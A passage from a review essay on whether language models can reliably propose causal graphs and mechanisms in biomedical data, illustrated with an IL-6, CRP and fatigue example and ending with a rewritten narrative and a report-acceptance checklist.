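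The links in step 1 show only co-occurrence, so an abstract that reports no association between CRP and fatigue would link them as strongly as one that reports a strong association. The check in step 4 is stricter, but by construction about one in ten of the random pairs would pass it. The plausibility score also appears to apply to the pair of concepts. If so, "CRP causes fatigue" and "CRP prevents fatigue" would get the same score.

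For three language models given retrieved abstracts, the revision loop reduced the share of failed statements from about 4.5% to between 1.5% and 2.1%. But AGATHA both guided the revisions and calculated the score, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. Llama 3.3 70B had an even lower rate, 1.2%, when it wrote without abstracts, though Tyagin and colleagues point out that it may have seen the later discoveries in training.

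Another, more independent test compared the explanations with papers published after the abstracts. The loop didn't help here, as similarity to the later papers fell very slightly for all three models. Domain experts reviewed explanations for only five pairs of concepts.

| System | What a claim needs in order to pass | What this mainly tests | How a false claim could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneAgent | An agent judges that database entries support it | Agreement with recorded biology | The entry is wrong, or the agent misreads it |
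| BIOGEN (hallucination rate) | The text around it contains at least one identifier | Traceability | The cited source doesn't address the claim |
| HGCR | It matches a stored relation or scores as plausible | Plausibility in light of the published literature | The two concepts are often discussed together |

None of these checks establishes that a mechanism was at work in the data that the system set out to explain.

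### What models know without looking anything up

Asking a language model whether a mechanism is real would take less effort, but how well this works depends on what information the model has about the relevant cells.

*Benchmarking biochemical networks generated by large language models* (Tewari, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 could recover the connections in a curated network from a list of its genes and other components. The models recovered between 37.70% and 63.87% of the 191 connections in the network, which describes how heart muscle cells enlarge under stress. They did well on the receptors that signals bind to and on pathways that many cell types share, and worse on gene regulation further downstream, which may be specific to heart cells. Results for two other signalling networks were similar.

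A peer reviewer objected that these figures measure only how many true connections the models found, not how many false ones they added. The heart-cell network has 106 components, so it has 106² = 11,236 possible connections. A model that listed all of them would recover 100% of the network, but fewer than 2% of its answers would be in the network. The reviewer added that some apparent errors might be real interactions that the curators had missed.

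In their reply, Tewari and colleagues added measures of precision, which showed that some models proposed many more extra connections than others. They were reluctant to call all of these connections false, for the reason the referee had given. The prompt probably also encouraged extra answers, since it asked for at least one interaction for every component.

Predicting experimental results was a harder test. The curated network correctly predicted 108 of 114 results, while the networks from the language models predicted between 7 and 38. Most of these simulations used only the connections that the models had got right, so the failures came from missing connections. If a model recovers each connection with a probability of 0.64, independently of the others, it will recover all the connections of a three-step mechanism only about 26% of the time. Restoring the extra connections substantially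 improved predictions for only one of the three signalling networks.

*Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Inference of Causal Structures in Biology* (Newsham, Kovačević and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's causal claims directly with experimental data. Researchers had used CRISPR to suppress one gene at a time in human cells and measured how the activity of the others changed. A gene counted as a cause of another if suppressing it significantly changed the other's activity, directly or indirectly. The language model Gemma 2 9B estimated the probability of a causal effect for each of the 9,900 ordered pairs among 100 cancer-related genes.

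Given only the gene names, the model had an AUROC of 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. Adding the cancer type and measurement type raised this to 0.625, the best result. Adding extracts from the literature about the two genes lowered the score in nearly every version of the prompt. This seems to be partly because gene pairs linked in the literature were not significantly more likely to show an effect in the experiment (p = 0.21).

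This result shows why a literature search has to match the context. A paper that links two genes in breast tissue may be a poor guide to what happens in leukaemia cells. The result is not a reason to avoid reading papers, because the model was small, the extracts included associations of every kind, and the papers may have been right about other cells.

A model's ability to explain a mechanism is also weak evidence for it. *Plausibility Is Not Prediction* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that reason step by step about whether a drug will change a gene's activity in a given cell line. In melanoma cells, 29.0% of the drug–gene pairs showed a change, but with one standard prompt a model predicted a change for 92.1% of the questions it answered. Even if those predictions included every real change, only about 31% of them could be right. When the researchers looked at one gene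 at a time, the systems were close to chance at telling which drugs affected it.

Yuan and colleagues blame such prompts for making the model judge one pair in isolation, because it can nearly always find some biological connection. They instead retrieve similar drugs and sort them by whether they changed the same gene. A simple weighted vote over these cases, with no language model involved, raised the AUROC within genes from 0.50 to 0.57, and to 0.63 when it could use all the data. The improvement is limited, but readers can usefully check a causal narrative in the same way, by looking for cases where the mechanism should have produced an effect and didn't.

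### Sentence 3: STAT3 in the liver

There is good evidence for the first added mechanism in the running example, "IL-6 raises CRP by activating STAT3 in the liver". *Dissociation of C-Reactive Protein Localizes and Amplifies Inflammation*, a review of CRP's biological role, broadly agrees with *Pentraxins* about the liver, IL-6 and STAT3.

Experiments also support the step through STAT3. *Biological significance of C-reactive protein, the ancient acute phase functionary* describes work on human liver-cancer cells treated with IL-6 and a second signalling protein, IL-1. STAT3 can bind to four sites in the CRP gene's control region, and when researchers altered any one of three of them, the cells made less CRP in response to the treatment. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the proposed step and the effect shrank.

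The sentence is therefore sound but incomplete as general biology. IL-1 also contributes, and so do proteins other than STAT3 that switch on the gene, including C/EBPβ. The experiments don't show how much of the variation in CRP among the 500 people arose through STAT3. IL-6 itself accounts for only 36% of that variation, so much of the rest may come from other influences. Measuring STAT3 activity in these people's livers would require biopsies, which nobody would take for this purpose.

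### Sentence 4: CRP and the brain

The claim "CRP causes fatigue by crossing the blood-brain barrier" is true only if CRP enters the brain from the blood and produces fatigue once there.

Sources disagree about the first link. According to *C-Reactive Protein and Neurological Autoimmune Diseases*, a recent review, CRP doesn't freely cross the barrier and has no known transport system, and its presence in the brain usually indicates a damaged barrier. *Hepatic but Not CNS-Expressed Human C-Reactive Protein Inhibits Experimental Autoimmune Encephalomyelitis*, a study in mice, cites growing evidence that CRP from the blood can cross. It adds that brain cells may also make CRP, so finding it in the brain doesn't show that it came from the blood.

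Differences in dose and form may explain some of the disagreement. *A meta-analysis investigating the relationship between inflammation in autoimmune disease* describes an experiment with radioactively labelled CRP in mice, in which high doses made the barrier more permeable and low doses did not. CRP in the blood has five units and can break up into single units, which penetrate tissue more easily. *Mood Disorder Begins in the Mouth*, a commentary on research into gum disease and anxiety in mice, suggests that the single units might cross the barrier, but treats the route as an open question.

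The second link has even less support. *Monomeric C-reactive protein potentiates microglia-mediated neuroinflammation in Alzheimer's disease* describes an experiment in which researchers injected single-unit CRP directly into the brain in a mouse model of restricted blood flow. The CRP activated the brain's immune cells and worsened the damage. This shows that CRP can be harmful once it is in the brain, but the injection bypassed the blood-brain barrier, and neither the injury nor the outcome resembles fatigue in people with moderately raised CRP.

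Cytokines, the group of signalling proteins that includes IL-6, offer a rival explanation for the link between CRP and fatigue. The review that casts doubt on CRP crossing the barrier freely lists several ways for cytokines to affect the brain. Some enter where the barrier is naturally leaky, some have their own transport, and some act on the blood vessel walls without entering. A language model asked to explain the link may well leave these out because they don't involve CRP.

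### What genes can add

Whether CRP causes fatigue at all is a separate question, and genetic data can help to answer it. Mendelian randomisation uses the fact that people inherit gene variants more or less at random. If a variant raises CRP, its carriers resemble the treatment group in a trial of a drug that raises CRP slightly for life. The estimated effect of CRP on fatigue is then

(difference in fatigue per copy of the variant) / (difference in CRP per copy of the variant).

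*The role of interleukin-6 signalling in pleural infection* lists the three assumptions behind the method. The variant must affect the supposed cause, share no causes with the outcome, and influence the outcome only through the supposed cause. Analyses of IL-6 signalling that use variants near the IL-6 receptor gene have closely matched the results of randomised trials, both positive and negative.

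For CRP and fatigue, the genetic evidence mostly counts against sentence 4. *Association of inflammation with depression and anxiety* found that variants that increase IL-6 signalling were associated with more fatigue, even after correction for multiple tests. Variants that raise CRP were associated with a lower risk of depressive and anxiety symptoms overall, the opposite of what sentence 4 implies. Fatigue wasn't among the individual symptoms for which that association remained significant after correction.

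An earlier analysis, *Dissecting the Association Between Inflammation, Metabolic Dysregulation, and Specific Depressive Symptoms*, found no evidence that CRP affects depressive symptoms when it used its main set of CRP variants. A broader set from across the genome suggested an effect on tiredness (p = 0.002), but the finding disappeared under a method less sensitive to unsuitable variants. The risk of including unsuitable variants is higher with a broad set, because many may raise CRP by increasing inflammation in general, which breaks the third assumption. The study also found no clear association between tiredness and one indirect measure of IL-6 signalling (p = 0.26), so the case for IL-6 isn't settled either.

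Given that IL-6 raises CRP, the chain implies that IL-6 affects fatigue only through CRP. The genetic results point towards IL-6 acting without CRP. If the 500 people were real, this conflict would need an explanation.

Measurement error could reconcile the two. If a single blood test captures a person's long-term IL-6 activity poorly, while CRP tracks it almost perfectly, CRP would account for the whole correlation between measured IL-6 and fatigue, even if CRP had no effect on fatigue. The three correlations would be the same, and PC would return the same chain.

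### Experiments that could decide

The observational data can't distinguish the three graphs, but genetic variants could. Suppose that one variant directly raises IL-6 by 0.10 standard deviations per copy and another directly raises CRP by the same amount. Multiplying by the effects along each path gives these predictions, in standard deviations per copy:

| Graph | IL-6 variant: CRP | IL-6 variant: fatigue | CRP variant: IL-6 | CRP variant: fatigue |
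|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL-6 → CRP → fatigue | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.05 |
| IL-6 ← CRP → fatigue | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| IL-6 ← CRP ← fatigue | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |

Every row is different, so the results would identify the right graph if it is one of these three. The results could also rule out all three. If the IL-6 variant changed fatigue and the CRP variant didn't, IL-6 would have to affect fatigue by some route other than CRP.

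The effects are small, however, so such analyses rely on very large cohorts. If 30% of the gene copies in the population carry the IL-6 variant, a study would need about 21,000 people, far more than the 500 in the example, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03 at the 5% level.

A randomised trial would answer the clinical question more directly. Researchers would give an IL-6 blocker or a placebo to people like those in the study and measure CRP and fatigue. Of the three graphs, only IL-6 → CRP → fatigue predicts that fatigue would fall. But even a clear benefit wouldn't show that CRP was responsible, because the drug would block every route from IL-6 to the brain. Testing CRP's role requires a second treatment that lowers CRP without changing IL-6.

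Neither the genetic analysis nor these trials would test the blood-brain barrier claim, since CRP could cause fatigue without entering the brain. To test it, researchers would have to check whether CRP from the blood reaches the brain at the levels found in the 500 people, and whether keeping it out reduces fatigue while blood CRP stays the same.

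## Deciding what the model may do and what the report may say

Outside evidence doesn't settle which of the three graphs is right for the 500 people. A language model could use its general knowledge to choose among them, but researchers disagree about whether it should, and the answer affects what a report can present as a finding.

### Explaining without deciding

Zheng and colleagues take the strictest position. They would let AI agents summarise the data, explain each method's assumptions, run the chosen algorithm and explain its output, but would not let them supply edges, directions, priors, constraints or causal conclusions.

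Their best argument is that once a language model has contributed to a graph, it is hard to tell afterwards where an arrow came from. An arrow from PC has a definite meaning because we know which data, assumptions and tests produced it. With a language model involved, an arrow may come from the dataset, a common belief in the training texts, the wording of the prompt or a hallucination. An agent might also change the graph in less obvious ways than drawing an arrow, such as dropping a variable, turning a hint about timing into a required order, or lowering a threshold until a hidden variable appears.

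Zheng and colleagues propose five design criteria, which they apply in an online platform called causal-learn+:

- Separation: the agent's suggestions stay outside the discovery algorithm.
- Visibility: users can see the preprocessing, the assumptions and the choice of method.
- Traceability: every part of the graph links back to the data, settings, diagnostics and user decisions behind it.
- Reversibility: users can inspect and undo any step the agent helped with.
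- User approval: background knowledge becomes a constraint only if the user accepts it.

Zheng and colleagues illustrate their rules with the 50-item personality questionnaire, which nearly 20,000 people answered. One algorithm looks for hidden variables behind the answers, and a second helps to orient the links between them. A careful agent could write that one cluster resembles conscientiousness, or that an arrow between two answers fits a hypothesis about abstract ideas. It should not present a hidden variable as a confirmed trait, infer a psychological mechanism from one arrow, or adjust thresholds to get the expected five traits. The example doesn't test the rules, because the graph comes from an earlier study and Zheng and colleagues describe what an agent should write without showing what theirs wrote.

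User approval is probably the weakest of the five criteria. A clinician who can't read a CPDAG may accept IL-6 → CRP because the agent explains it convincingly. The log would then record a human decision, although the direction came from the model. Approval adds support for the direction only when the person has grounds for it that are independent of the agent's explanation.

### Helping with the search

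Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, allow the model a little more. They would let it guide the search for a graph that fits the data, but not determine whether an edge exists or which way it points, even indirectly through priors.

One of their arguments is that a language model predicts each word from all the words before it, whereas a causal graph relates each variable only to its direct causes. This seems weak to me as an objection, because the way a model predicts words doesn't limit which facts it can learn from them. Their argument about priors is better. Several hybrid systems add the model's opinion to the statistical score of a graph G:

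σ(G; D) + σ(G; λ),

where the first term measures the fit to the data D and the second the agreement with the model's opinions λ. Wu and colleagues object that the two terms have different scales, so either can swamp the other. Adding a log prior to a log likelihood is ordinary Bayesian practice, but the prior has to be a meaningful probability, and the confidence that language models state in causal claims is a poor guide to their accuracy. The problem is worst within an equivalence class. All its graphs fit equally well, so the model's opinion alone decides between them, however large the sample.

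Wu and colleagues tested such priors with GPT-4 on 14 small benchmark networks. They wrote one set of prompts from carefully edited background texts and another from general sources such as Wikipedia. The scoring rejected few of the model's wrong priors with either set. Better prompts reduced errors, but only because people had edited the texts.

They also tested their own proposal on ten networks, with 1,000 samples each. Using a language model to remove unlikely pairs of variables before the search gave a better starting point than statistical filtering on medium and large networks, but not on small ones. When language models suggested changes during the search, GPT-4 did best, while GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 roughly matched conventional methods. These models are old, and their training data may have included some of the networks.

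The proposal also seems to conflict with its own rule. If the model removes a pair and no later step can restore it, the model has decided that the edge doesn't exist. The model can also determine edge directions by guiding the search, because when three graphs tie, a search that returns only one may return whichever it reaches first.

### Letting the data accept or reject

In Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CauScientist*, the language model may propose edges and directions, but a statistical score has a veto. The system works in four steps:

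1. A conventional algorithm and a language model each produce a graph, and the system keeps the one with the better score.
2. The language model proposes adding, deleting or reversing one edge.
3. The system rejects invalid proposals, such as those that create a loop, and accepts the others only if they improve the score.
4. It stores each rejected proposal so that the model can avoid repeating it, and continues until it reaches a limit or five proposals in a row fail to improve the score.

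The score is the Bayesian information criterion, BIC = −2 ln L + k ln N, where L is the likelihood, k the number of parameters and N the sample size. Lower scores are better.

On Alarm, a network of 37 variables, Qwen3-32B alone made an average of 61.8 edge errors, and AVICI, a neural causal-discovery method, alone made 19.4. CauScientist made 17.8 when it combined the two, so the language model's proposals removed fewer than two errors on average.

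The largest reported gain, from an F1 score of 33.3 to 87.1, is on a network with five variables and four true arrows. The baseline, FCI, found all four arrows with a precision of 20%, so it must have returned 20 arrows, one for every ordered pair of variables. Almost any method would improve on that. The language model alone got this network completely right, so combining it with FCI gave a worse result than using it alone.

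The running example shows what such a veto can do within an equivalence class. The table gives each graph's BIC relative to a graph with no edges, for linear Gaussian data from the 500 people.

| Graph | Relative BIC |
|---|---|
| IL-6 → CRP → fatigue | −354.6 |
| IL-6 ← CRP → fatigue | −354.6 |
| IL-6 ← CRP ← fatigue | −354.6 |
| IL-6 → CRP → fatigue, plus IL-6 → fatigue | −348.4 |
| IL-6 → CRP ← fatigue | −304.1 |

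The veto would stop a model from adding a direct edge or making CRP a collider. But if the search starts from the first graph, a proposal to reverse IL-6 → CRP leaves the score unchanged, so the system rejects it. If the search starts from the second graph, the system rejects the opposite proposal for the same reason. Either way, it keeps the direction in the starting graph, and a reader may think that the data confirmed it. CauScientist estimates the likelihood with neural networks, so small estimation errors could also make either direction score higher by chance.

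The published tests largely avoid this problem because their data include experiments on every variable in turn. With experimental data, graphs in the same class can receive different scores, but few clinical datasets include experiments.

*DMCD*, by the company Causify AI, gives statistical tests less control over the final graph. GPT-5.2 drafts a graph from the names and descriptions of the variables, and independence tests then flag edges that may be missing or unnecessary. The language model receives the flags and can revise the graph or leave it unchanged. Nothing flags a wrong edge direction if the draft is in the same equivalence class as the correct graph, so any of the three IL-6 graphs would pass.

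On six environmental variables, DMCD reached an F1 score of 0.75, compared with 0.50 for the best conventional method. On data from a chemical plant with 33 variables, it scored 0.21, compared with 0.18. It also beat every conventional method on data from computer systems. But the paper doesn't give the draft's score before testing, so we can't tell how much the tests contributed. Experts also drew some of the reference graphs, and a model that has learned from the same literature as the experts will tend to agree with them.

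### The case for combining knowledge and data

*Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) argues for hybrid methods because a typical study mixes familiar variables with new ones. A language model can supply the known relations even if it has only memorised them, and the data can help with the rest.

They also show why the usual benchmarks can't answer the question. GPT-4 reproduced every edge of two small networks, Asia and Cancer, when given only each network's name and variables. It also recovered part of two larger networks, Child and Alarm. Peng and colleagues used the same four networks, though with different language models.

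Srivastava and colleagues therefore collected four expert graphs published after the tested model's training cutoff. The table shows the best F1 score for each type of method on their non-linear data.

| Graph | Variables | Data only | Language model only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, respiratory | 11 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 11 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Swedish bus delays | 11 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
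| COVID-19, complications | 63 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The hybrid was best every time, although no method worked on the largest graph. This is the strongest evidence here for letting a model contribute to the graph. The evidence is limited because the hybrid's result for each graph is the better of two versions, and because the researchers simulated data where the original data were unavailable.

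The hybrid also runs PC but keeps every edge the language model predicted, even when a test finds independence, which is the opposite of a veto. It applies the model's edge directions first. Srivastava and colleagues tried pruning the hybrid's graph with statistical tests, and accuracy fell. But by their description, they removed the edges with the smallest p-values, which have the strongest statistical support, so the drop is only weak evidence about whether pruning could help.

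I think both sides can be right because they want different things. A scientist choosing the next experiment wants the best available guess, which a hybrid graph may well provide. But a clinician reading about the 500 people needs to know what those data show, and a hybrid graph hides that. A system can serve both by storing the algorithm's graph unchanged and listing the model's suggestions separately. The analyst would adopt a suggestion only as a stated assumption, supported by a source other than the model. Causal-Copilot could handle its plausibility review this way.

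### Mechanism cards and multiplicity statements

McCormick proposes two additions to any report that claims a mechanism. The first, a mechanism card, is a short appendix listing the assumptions and what they establish. It must include at least one falsifier, meaning a possible result that would rule the mechanism out. A card for the running example could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
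| Question | What would lowering IL-6 do to fatigue? |
| Assumptions about the mechanism | No hidden common causes, no feedback loops, no effects that cancel exactly, linear effects |
| Assumptions about measurement | One blood sample reflects a person's usual IL-6 and CRP; the fatigue score means the same for everyone |
| What these establish | CRP has a direct link to each of the other two variables and is not a common effect of them |
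| What remains open | The direction of both links |
| Falsifier | A treatment that lowers CRP alone changes neither IL-6 nor fatigue |

The second, a multiplicity statement, gives the range of answers that remain when the data don't determine one, and the conclusions that hold for all of them. Here it would state that lowering IL-6 by one standard deviation reduces fatigue by 0.30 standard deviations in one graph and not at all in the other two, and that CRP is a cause of at least one of the other variables in all three.

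McCormick accepts that when several graphs give the same answer to the question asked, reporting one of them is enough for that question, but points out that a narrative usually makes further claims, on which the graphs may differ. For example, the two graphs in which IL-6 has no effect on fatigue differ on whether CRP affects it.

### Looking for failure first

Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that it has become harder to justify reporting results without first trying to refute them. Researchers often skipped these checks because they took time, but agents can now run them with little more effort than it takes to produce the results.

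Under the falsification-first standard, the agent that produces an analysis must also look for ways the analysis could be wrong. The agent proposes rival explanations and runs checks that the conclusion should fail if it is due to confounding, selection, measurement error or an arbitrary choice of method. Authors publish these attempts with the claim, and reviewers can use their own agents to challenge it.

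To show the danger, they gave two agents the same US health survey. One had to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no relation. Both succeeded with defensible methods. For each extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D, the first agent found a depression score 0.045 points lower (95% interval −0.068 to −0.023), and the second found a score 0.005 points higher (−0.050 to 0.060).

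These results are compatible, because the second interval contains the first estimate. Fa and Culjak call them conflicting, but they conflict only when someone restates them as "vitamin D is linked to less depression" and "there is no link".

Fa and Culjak cite POPPER as evidence that the standard is practical. This system designs a series of tests for a hypothesis while controlling the rate of false positives. It performed about as well as bioinformaticians with PhD-level training, in far less time, but it only analyses existing databases. In the running example, that kind of analysis could reveal whether the missing edge between IL-6 and fatigue depends on the significance level. It couldn't tell the three graphs apart using the same three variables, so Fa and Culjak also want agents to design new experiments.

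### Whether any of this helps readers

None of these papers tests whether its proposal leads to better reports or better judgements by readers. Peng, Wu, Srivastava and their colleagues measure graph accuracy, as does *DMCD*. Zheng and colleagues leave the effect on overinterpretation to future work. McCormick suggests how a benchmark could score whether a system preserves all the compatible answers, but doesn't run one. Fa and Culjak demonstrate a problem but don't test their solution.

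The closest evidence is that the literature-search systems overstated fewer conclusions when they had the full documents and instructions to match claims to evidence. That study scored the texts but didn't test what readers concluded from them. A direct test would give clinicians the same result either as a single explanation or with a multiplicity statement, then ask what they would prescribe. A longer report might lead busy readers to skip the caveats.

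### The six sentences, rewritten

The case for rewriting the IL-6 narrative therefore rests on accuracy.

| Original | Revised |
|---|---|
| 1. IL-6 and CRP are linked (r = 0.60). | In these 500 people, IL-6 and CRP were linked (r = 0.60). |
| 2. IL-6 raises CRP. | If no unmeasured factor drives both, one of them affects the other, but the data do not show which. |
| 3. It does so by activating STAT3 in the liver. | Hypothesis, not tested here: IL-6 raises CRP partly by activating STAT3 in the liver, as the review *Pentraxins* describes. |
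| 4. CRP causes fatigue by crossing the blood-brain barrier. | CRP and fatigue were also linked (r = 0.50), and the data do not show the direction of this link either. |
| 5. CRP carries the whole effect of IL-6 on fatigue. | The analysis found no direct link between IL-6 and fatigue (partial correlation 0.01, 95% interval −0.07 to 0.10), though a weak one remains possible. |
| 6. Lowering IL-6 should relieve fatigue. | These data do not show whether lowering IL-6 would relieve fatigue, so they are not a reason to prescribe a drug that does so. |

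Sentence 4 no longer mentions the blood-brain barrier. That mechanism is poorly supported, and including it even as a hypothesis would suggest a causal direction that the data don't establish.

The report should then list the three graphs and name a test that would separate them. The best single test is a randomised trial of a treatment that lowers CRP without acting directly on IL-6 or fatigue. If it lowered CRP by one standard deviation, the graphs would predict these changes, in standard deviations:

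| Compatible graph | IL-6 | Fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| IL-6 → CRP → fatigue | No change | Falls by 0.50 |
| IL-6 ← CRP → fatigue | Falls by 0.60 | Falls by 0.50 |
| IL-6 ← CRP ← fatigue | Falls by 0.60 | No change |

With about 63 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting the change in fatigue at the 5% level. If the treatment lowered CRP by only half a standard deviation, the trial would need about 250 people per group. If no such treatment is available, the same comparison can be made using a gene variant that acts directly on CRP, but this requires a far larger sample.

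### An acceptance checklist

A report that fails any of these checks should go back for revision.

| Check | What a program can do | What needs an expert |
|---|---|---|
| The report includes the algorithm's original graph, its assumptions and the sample size. | Copy them from the stored output | Judge whether the assumptions are believable |
| It lists every edge, direction or constraint that a person or language model added. | Log each change | Approve each one on independent grounds |
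| Every claim about the measured variables agrees with the output. | Compare claims with edge marks and numbers | Settle ambiguous wording and review a sample of the program's decisions |
| The narrative changes when the data change. | Rerun it on edited data | Choose edits with a known correct response |
| Every added mechanism is marked as a hypothesis and has a source. | Find candidate sources | Read them and judge whether they apply to these patients |
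| The report gives all the compatible graphs, or the range of answers they imply. | Calculate them | Decide which differences matter in practice |
| It names a result that would prove the explanation wrong. | Suggest tests and calculate what each graph predicts | Decide whether the test is feasible and ethical |
| It doesn't recommend treatment on the basis of the graph alone. | Flag advice, including phrases such as "promising target" | Weigh benefits, harms and other evidence |

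McCormick likewise leaves it to human experts to state defensible assumptions, design experiments that distinguish between the alternatives, and decide which claims are about mechanisms rather than predictions. One person may not be able to do all of this. Someone who understands CPDAGs may not know whether a CRP assay is reliable, and an immunologist may not know that PC assumes there are no hidden common causes.
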